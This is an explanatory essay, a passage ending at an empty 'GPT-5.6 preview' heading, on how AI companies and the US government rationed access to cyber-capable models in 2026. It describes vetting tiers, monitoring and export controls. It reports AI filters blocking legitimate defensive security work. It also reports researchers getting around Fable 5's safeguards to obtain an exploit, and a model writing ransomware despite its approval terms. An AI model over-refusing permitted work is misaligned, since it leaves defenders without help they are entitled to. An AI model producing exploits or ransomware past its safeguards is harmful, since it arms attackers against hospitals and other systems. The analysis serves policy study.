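# Fair and legitimate procedures for rationing access to dangerous AI capabilities

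## What it means to ration access to an AI capability

Rationing means deciding who may have something beneficial when not everyone who wants it will get it. Health services ration donor organs, intensive-care beds and expensive drugs. In 2026 AI companies, and then the US government, rationed access to AI models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model only to organisations it had selected. OpenAI was still restricting releases this way in November, when it offered GPT-6 Cyber first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, 2026). A hospital, or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, can have an excellent reason to want such a model and still not get it.

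### A flaw in hospital software

Rationing access to these capabilities is difficult partly because they are dual-use, meaning they serve both protection and attack. For example, more than 100,000 healthcare providers use OpenEMR, a free medical records system, to store data on more than 200 million patients. In the winter of 2025–26, the security firm AISLE ran an AI analyser over OpenEMR's code and found dozens of flaws, 38 of which now have entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software*. The worst of them could have let anyone with a login break into the patient database, copy it and alter records. AISLE reported the first flaws to the developers in mid-January and proposed a repair for each flaw. Most of the repairs went out on 11 February.

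A criminal with the same analyser could have had the same list in January. Attackers and defenders do the same work to find a flaw. They read the code, guess where a check is missing, and run the program to test the guess. A careful defender, like an attacker, then wants a working break-in, to prove to the developers that the flaw is real. Their work diverges after that, when the defender reports the flaw to the developers and the attacker uses it to get into the system.

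Anthropic's experience suggests that it would be hard to build a model that can defend software but not attack it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was never trained specifically to attack software. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. In one test, the company's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In May 2026 Google disclosed that a group of criminal hackers had used an AI model to find and weaponise a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool (recounted in Medcrypt's *What an AI-Discovered Zero-Day Means for Medical Device Security*, 2026).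 By Google's account, the vendor patched the flaw before the hackers could use it at scale.

### How developers control access

A developer that wants to give defenders access to a model and keep attackers out must first keep control of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out that the developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can neither recall it nor see who is using it for what.

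Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service instead of giving them its weights. The term comes from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), which compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Shevlane divides the controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what and how much, including through vetting, monitoring, quotas and the power to close accounts. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy of the system without them.

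Shevlane also explains why a developer can't get the same result by publishing a model with some pieces missing. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, released their chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it. With structured access, a developer can approve one applicant, refuse another, and later reverse either decision. This improves safety, and it also replaces a single decision about publication with a long series of decisions about people.

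Developers usually group those decisions. Tiered release means giving different groups different capabilities, or the same capability at different times. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to everyone and a related model, Mythos 5, only to partners it had already vetted, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). A trusted access programme is a company scheme that relaxes a model's safeguards for vetted applicants, so that the model stops refusing requests that look like hacking. The similar term "trusted partner" comes from the US government's framework and means an organisation that may use a model before its public release.

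The purpose of access also matters. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, separates access for governments, independent evaluators and defenders. Access for the general public is a fourth kind. A government preview lets officials examine a model for national security risks before release. It can last up to 30 days under the framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Independent evaluators want to know how dangerous the model is and whether its safeguards hold. Defenders want to use it on their own systems, and most other people want it for work unrelated to security.

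A good argument for admitting one of these groups may not apply to another. Testers can claim access because they are competent and independent, while a hospital's claim depends on what it has to protect. A government's interest in safety does not guarantee it access either. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, was reportedly about to go without new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Testing access also matters for decisions about the other kinds of access, because everyone who makes them relies on somebody's estimate of the danger.

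### From GPT-2 to Mythos

Developers were restricting access to models well before any model could break into a browser. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing. It published a much smaller version and later adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions over time and giving them to selected partners early. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released four model sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper records how such a plan can fail. In 2022 the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service. Shevlane's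 early example of structured access is GPT-3, which OpenAI ran on its own servers for approved users. He does not count GPT-2, because those who received it held a copy they could alter. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users, partly so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. By 2026 the models were far more dangerous, but RUSI found that each company was still setting its own terms ad hoc.

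### Why this is rationing when software costs nothing to copy

The restriction on Mythos raised a question of fair shares because it withheld a benefit from organisations with a good claim to it, as well as from criminals. Had it kept out only criminals, it would have been a safety rule, like a ban on selling explosives. The question arises even though a model, unlike a supply of kidneys, isn't used up when one hospital uses it. *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quoted Sha Edathumparampil, chief digital and information officer of the hospital group Baptist Health South Florida, as observing that "healthcare appears absent from the partner list" of organisations Anthropic had admitted.

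Tolerance for risk is part of what is scarce. Each new user adds some chance that the capability reaches an attacker, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee, and the harm then falls mostly on people who had no say. If every organisation with access independently has a 0.5% chance per year of such a leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, with 50 organisations, and about 45% with 120. The 0.5% figure is invented, but the group sizes are roughly those at issue in April 2026, when the White House opposed a plan to give some 70 more organisations access to Mythos, bringing the total to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

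Real applicants differ in the risk they bring, which makes it harder to decide fairly. Edathumparampil describes hospitals as dependent on old platforms and short of money for security tools. These conditions give a hospital a strong need for the model, but they may also make it riskier to give the hospital access. However, a company that runs the model on its own service can close a compromised account, so leaked access does less lasting damage than leaked weights. The extra risk from each user also shrinks as rival models catch up. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June that some open models were already finding bugs at a similar level.

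Time is also scarce, because a software patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until they install it. Anthropic's researchers measured how quickly Mythos Preview could build exploits from published patches for flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The first demonstration exploit took 31 minutes. The model crashed the system with 18 of the 21 flaws and built eight distinct exploits that gained higher privileges. Those eight cost roughly $2,000 each, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours. Hospitals can't patch that fast, because they have to upgrade slowly to keep clinical systems running.

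A defender with early access can find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool, which Carlini and colleagues give as the purpose of the limited release. The same model is much less useful to the defender six months later, since attackers may have one too by then. An applicant who is told "not yet" therefore loses a benefit that later admission won't restore. Companies seem to understand this. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that trusted-partner status may be among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

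Computing power is the most familiar kind of shortage here, and the most disputed in the Mythos case. Every query occupies expensive processors. In a draft that Anthropic published by accident, the company called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and said it would need to become much more efficient before a general release, The Information reported. US officials worried that more users would limit the government's own use, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by The Edge Singapore. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The draft and the reply could both be true, since serving 120 organisations takes far less capacity than serving the public, but outsiders could not tell whether the shortage was real.

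Open weights would not remove this limit. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, on one's own machines took at least eight top-end processors, which cost $200,000 or more upfront, not including servers.

The right way to ration access depends on the reason for limiting it. If the worry is leaks, it makes sense to vet applicants and monitor how they use the model. If processors are scarce, the company needs quotas, a queue or a higher price. AI companies have so far preferred usage limits to price rises, according to an interview in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. If the aim is to give defenders a head start, the restriction ought to end when the head start does. When applicants are told only that access is limited, neither they nor anyone else can judge whether the rule fits its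 purpose.

### Just, legitimate, accepted

An allocation of access is just, in the sense used here, if the organisations that get access have the strongest claims to it, given their needs, the people they protect and the risks they bring. People can reasonably disagree about whether a company meets this standard if it admits cloud providers and leaves out hospitals. Securing one cloud provider protects thousands of its customers, including some hospitals. But a failure in a hospital can injure patients, and some of its older systems will never receive a patch. Better data would narrow this disagreement, but some of it would remain, because people weigh a small chance of deaths against widespread financial loss in different ways.

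Whether the company is entitled to make the choice at all is a separate question. Legitimacy is a decision-maker's standing to make decisions that even people who disagree with them have reason to accept. A judge can have this standing and still decide a case wrongly, while a stranger who divides a disputed estate perfectly still lacks it. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI voices unease about its own standing. It says it does not consider it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promises objective criteria and automated checks instead. These may well reduce favouritism, but they don't settle who has the standing to decide, because OpenAI still writes the criteria and decides who reaches the highest tier.

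Shevlane borrows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom to do something and a power over what others may do. Publishing a model's weights gives each user the freedom to run it but no power over the rules that others must follow, and it makes common rules harder to enforce. People affected by a dangerous capability, including those who never use it, can share in that power only through an institution that constrains whoever controls access.

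Acceptance, finally, is a fact about people's attitudes, which a survey could measure. People can easily confuse it with legitimacy or assume that anyone who complies also accepts. In June 2026 OpenAI complied when the Trump administration asked it to limit a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved, but it said in the same announcement that such a process should not become the "long-term default", as O'Brien reported. Silence is even weaker evidence of acceptance, because a small clinic that has never heard of a trusted access programme won't complain about being outside it. Even a scrupulously fair procedure may not win acceptance, since an applicant who loses under it may stay angry for years.

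RUSI objects to the 2026 arrangements mostly on grounds of legitimacy. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but asks who sets the tiers, whether outsiders can read the criteria, and what applicants can do if they are put on "the wrong side of the line". Health services have faced the same questions for decades from patients refused a treatment. The best-developed answer is accountability for reasonableness, a theory by the philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin. It holds that legitimacy depends on how decision-makers reach, explain and revise their decisions, and it does not require everyone to agree first on what a just allocation would be. For AI, the question is what procedure a company or government would have to follow to give a defender it turns away good reason to accept the refusal, even if the defender thinks it mistaken. A further question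 is how much of that procedure is still possible when some of the reasons are dangerous to publish and the decision is due within days.

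## How AI companies decide who gets access

In April 2026 Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview. By November an ordinary security team could apply for a newer Mythos model through a web portal, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days. OpenAI was running a similar programme by then. Both companies' rules set out who may apply and what evidence to send, but they contain little about how reviewers weigh that evidence and no figures on how many applicants are accepted.

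### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners on 7 April. Most were large technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Apple and CrowdStrike, but they also included a bank, JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement did not name them. It gave companies no way to apply, though people who maintain open-source software could ask for access through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source.

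Price kept few partners out at first, because Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would join the first 50 or so. It also gave the clearest account of how the company chose partners. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic", and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access.

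A test based on reach favours suppliers over the organisations they supply. OpenEMR, with more than 200 million patients, might pass it, but no single hospital could. Many of the new partners were vendors, but the June group also included healthcare organisations, which partly addressed a complaint from Baptist Health's Edathumparampil that his sector was missing.

Anthropic did not publish a full list of members or countries. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Citing one unnamed person, the newspaper also listed 14 countries friendly to the United States, including Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a TechCrunch report reposted as Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical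 Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

By 9 June about 200 organisations, including the US government, had access to Mythos, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). That was well above the total of 120 that the White House had opposed in April. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government, among others, in the weeks before the expansion, but it did not explain how it and the government had settled their disagreement.

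The partners used the model to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic considers this an undercount because it comes from a survey of only some partners. The figure suggests that organisations outside the group were missing something valuable. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and the group's 200 members are at most about one in a thousand of those.

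In August Anthropic found a way to serve more defenders without vetting each one for direct access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt the model directly. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a business customer's code and returns flaws with suggested repairs, but doesn't let the customer ask for an exploit. The company was also helping security vendors build the model into their own products in the same way.

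Indirect access could matter more to a small hospital than a place in Glasswing, because the hospital wouldn't need staff who know how to direct the model. Indirect access still carries some risk, because a precise description of a flaw is a large part of what an attacker needs. That risk depends heavily on whether customers scan only code they own.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started a second programme in April because the automatic filters on its public models, which block requests resembling hacking, also blocked some requests from people protecting their own systems. Users who believed the filters had blocked legitimate work could apply through the first application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. Approval relaxed the filters on the Opus and Sonnet models, which were weaker than Mythos at cybersecurity.

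The programme divided blocked activity into two kinds, which Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* sets out. The company classed writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk as prohibited uses because they have little or no defensive value, and an ordinary application could not unblock them. It classed exploiting a vulnerability or building offensive tools as high-risk dual use. The filters blocked these activities by default, but a vetted defender could unblock them.

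In a September approval letter, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told an applicant that the filters would now allow the uses described in the application, on one named account. The company would keep monitoring that account and reserved the right to narrow or revoke the approval if the activity strayed from those uses.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into this programme and divided the combined programme into three tiers. All three tiers include Mythos, so the merger greatly widened access to it. The public still gets models whose safeguards "block most cyber work" (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

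Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the current rules for three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access is for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and it adds penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts) and developing exploits. Specialized Access covers the riskiest tests on systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and existing Glasswing members move into this tier. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25.

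Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. A volunteer who maintains a medical records system can use Mythos to check a suspected flaw, but can't get access on their own to the tier that covers developing exploits. The line between the two activities may be hard to draw in practice, because careful defenders also write exploits. Hospitals and power companies don't qualify for the top tier just because they run critical infrastructure, and Anthropic expects most such organisations to need only Defense Access.

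Activities currently off limits in every tier include mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference, as well as any request with a stated malicious purpose.

#### From application to approval

An individual applies through Anthropic's portal with an original passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its administrators applies on behalf of everyone. Both describe their security work and how they will use the model.

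Organisations must also declare that they have certain protections in place. Defense Access applicants need multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and must replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, their login method must also resist phishing. Red Team applicants need background checks on staff, devices the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. The page does not describe any inspection by Anthropic to verify these declarations.

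Red Team Access also requires proof of competence. The evidence required depends on the type of applicant, and providing all of it doesn't guarantee approval. A testing firm can qualify for consideration with any one of four credentials, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with none of these must show it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted document from its work. An in-house team must document its organisation's security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

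Anthropic reviews applications itself, except those for Specialized Access, which it reviews with the US government. Applicants for this tier must show that they have authority to test critical systems and must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. The rules do not specify who the reviewers are or how much of the checking is automatic.

For a time the help page was more forthcoming about refusals. In the version that Anthropic published in October, it listed five factors that could count against an organisation:

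- its main business falls outside defence against cyberattacks;
- Anthropic can't confirm who it is or what it does;
- it operates where a government might compel it to share access, or where the capability might be diverted;
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers;
- it has applied for a tier with stricter requirements.

The current version omits this list. Applicants can still learn from that version which documents to send, but not that selling mainly to police forces may hurt their chances.

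The target for a decision is two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though according to the page, Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that access while their request for a higher tier is reviewed, which makes delays less harmful. Refused applicants can still use the public models and may reapply after seven days.

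#### Monitoring and other limits

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse, and must accept human review of requests that its automatic systems flag. Some organisations already exempt from data retention can stay exempt. Retention is awkward for defenders because the data may describe unrepaired flaws in their own products. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, advises teams in German-speaking countries to settle this with their data protection and security officers before they apply.

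Membership covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate approval for each service, and it must usually keep the clients from prompting the model themselves. A clinic that hires an outside firm to protect its network therefore depends on that firm getting approval.

Approval also affects only cybersecurity. Anthropic keeps its safeguards on research biology in every tier, so joining doesn't help a vaccine researcher whose questions are blocked by those safeguards.

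### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent was called Trusted Access for Cyber before the company brought it under the name Daybreak. In May it had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw and offered harmless alternatives, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but then refused to attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for specialists, carried out the attack on a test service.

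OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than the ordinary model, and did not intend it to be much more skilled. OpenAI's access levels mostly rationed permission to use abilities that the public model already had, whereas Glasswing had rationed a model that outsiders could not use at all.

Daybreak now has two tiers above the standard service. According to OpenAI's help page, Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as assessing vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and for controlled research into vulnerabilities. Users with Red access need further approval to use the specialist model GPT-6 Cyber.

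The tier also determines which models become more permissive. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red. An independent researcher on OpenAI's programme therefore usually works with older models than a company's red team does. Anthropic lets individuals use its newest Mythos model but restricts the tasks they can do with it.

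An individual must be at least 18, hold a paid plan and pass an identity check. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, the account also needs a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity at login. The programme isn't open in every region. Organisations go through a separate process, in which OpenAI may ask about their cybersecurity capabilities and planned work.

OpenAI says it considers identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It does not publish how much weight each factor gets. The last factor could help a company whose software protects thousands of customers, but it is unclear whether it would help a clinic that protects only its own patients. Buying more from OpenAI does not guarantee access.

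Approved users must use Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't extend it to their customers. OpenAI monitors for misuse and may still block requests it considers risky. Its guide contains no target time for a decision. If an individual fails verification, support staff can't override the result or explain the checks behind it.

The verification process has gone wrong at least once. After correcting a technical fault, OpenAI removed access from the individual Blue accounts the fault had affected. The company apologised and said the fault was its own error, but it asked those users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

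### The programmes compared

| | Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Cyber Verification Program, since October 2026 | Daybreak, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get in | Organisations Anthropic selected; open-source maintainers could apply through another scheme | Organisations in any tier; individuals in Defense only | Organisations in Blue or Red; individuals normally in Blue only |
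| What applicants submit | No public form for companies | Proof of identity, description of work, declaration of security controls; proof of competence for Red Team | Identity check and security key for individuals; details of capabilities and planned work for organisations |
| Who decides | Anthropic, in discussion with the US government | Anthropic; with the US government for Specialized | OpenAI |
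| Main stated criteria | Damage an attack on the organisation's code could do; its security | Type of work, verified identity, security controls | Identity and trust, risk, intended use, contribution to wider security |
| What approval unlocks | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with fewer blocks | Fewer refusals on certain models; GPT-6 Cyber needs extra approval |
| Target for a decision | None announced | Two days for Defense; two weeks for Red Team; none for Specialized | None announced |

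### What applicants have experienced

Public accounts by applicants are few, and each describes one person's case. The security practitioner Graham Helton triggered Anthropic's filters in April when he asked its coding tool to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) says he applied to the Cyber Verification Program and was approved a few days later. The approval excluded ransomware, but he reports that the model wrote some for him anyway, and he writes that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust".

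If Helton's account is right, the filters blocked a fairly harmless request before he joined the programme and let a forbidden one through afterwards. His account covers one user and one model, Opus 4.7, six months before Anthropic redesigned the programme, so it can't show how often either mistake happens now.

Another researcher was approved more quickly. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that its author was blocked in the morning, applied under their own name, and was approved that afternoon. The author complained that the system took no account of who was asking until it had verified them. Both waits are roughly consistent with the two-business-day target that Anthropic advertised at the time. Neither account covers Red Team or Specialized Access, where the waits are longer.

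In November a developer's post about being blocked while working on his own project collected more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News. According to Cornelißen, the developer asked Claude Code to look for simple security holes in the project. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He completed the analysis with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, rather than go through the exemption programme.

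Anthropic's usage policy allows people to test systems they own, but a filter can't determine who owns the code. In October, the company's help page still listed finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code among the things any user could do with the public models. The current page mentions reviewing code and patching known issues but omits that example. The developer's case also shows that vetting is a limited safeguard, because anyone willing to use a slightly weaker open model can avoid it, including attackers and defenders in a hurry.

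Under Anthropic's written rules, a public track record can help a firm, but it can't get an individual into the Red Team tier. A small testing company can submit a credit for a reported vulnerability instead of the longer list of documents Anthropic otherwise asks for, and reviewers prefer evidence they can check in a public registry to a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. Anecdotes don't settle whether a well-known researcher gets a faster or more favorable answer than an unknown one with the same skills, because nobody has published a comparison.

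Companies that gain access have a reason to publicise it. SecurityBrief US quoted the chief product officer of the security firm ArmorCode praising what verified access would do for its customers, and Escape, which sells automated security testing, announced its own admission on its website. Firms that are refused have little to gain from announcing it. The publicised cases therefore probably make the programmes look more generous than they are.

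Approval and refusal rates would help to correct for this, but neither company's programme pages give any. In its rules before the October redesign, Anthropic acknowledged that it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake. Without the number of applications and a breakdown by applicant type and country, outsiders can't tell how common those mistakes are or whether they mostly affect small organisations that lack the right paperwork.

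## How governments decide who gets access

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who could use their most capable models, though the White House had already objected to one expansion of access to Mythos. In a little over five weeks that summer, the US government set up a voluntary review scheme, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names the company had shared with officials. None of these steps relied on a law written for AI.

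### The executive order of 2 June

US officials were already testing some unreleased models. In May they reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the leading labs were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a scheme with three parts:

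1. A classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A voluntary preview. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Joint selection of trusted partners. Developers can work with the government to choose who gets the model early.

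The 30 days come before the partners get access, so the public may wait considerably longer. The order says early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure, but it gives no other criteria for choosing partners and no way for an organisation to apply.

A separate clause directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Glasswing had mostly left out defenders like these. But the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it is therefore unclear how agencies would pay for the help.

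The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale told clients the same day, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, that developers still decide when to release and that the government has no veto. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The article also quotes an early objection from Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute. Koopman wrote that a developer can decline the preview but "You can't decline the label", because the NSA assigns it using a test that the developer can neither see nor contest.

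### The export-control directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

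On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The rule applied inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

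Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which is quick to issue and privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but is-informed letters don't require their sign-off, S&P Global (2026) reported. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed Lutnick's letter.

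The letter cited two legal powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the military-intelligence concern a factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

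It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who prompts Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, still on the Commerce Department's website, that do not treat remote access to cloud software as an export.

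The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply, that a foreign lab could partly copy a model by training its own on a huge number of the model's answers. It argues that this is probably not enough, because the regulations already exclude a program's machine-readable code from this rule, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the directive in court.

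The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the same demonstration exploit. It wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Kessler told Congress that the government had assessed the risks itself.

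Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the flaw, but other people can check part of its account by running the same models. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

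### How Anthropic's models came back

The US government first restored access to Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick signed a second letter that lifted the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. A source told Reuters that the list included more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them large corporations, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). About 200 organisations had access to Mythos before the directive, so many of Anthropic's existing partners still lacked access.

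The letter said that Commerce had evaluated the risk of the model being diverted and that Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards. It didn't explain why these organisations made the list and others did not. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

Fable 5 remained unavailable for four more days, so the government briefly allowed access to the more dangerous version, Mythos 5, while withholding the safer one. That makes some sense if the aim was to give defenders a head start, because Mythos 5 went only to approved organisations, while anyone could have used Fable 5, including an attacker who knew Amazon's technique.

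The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

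After the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for its other partners in the United States and abroad. The company evidently thought it wise to involve officials in these decisions even though no export order required it.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

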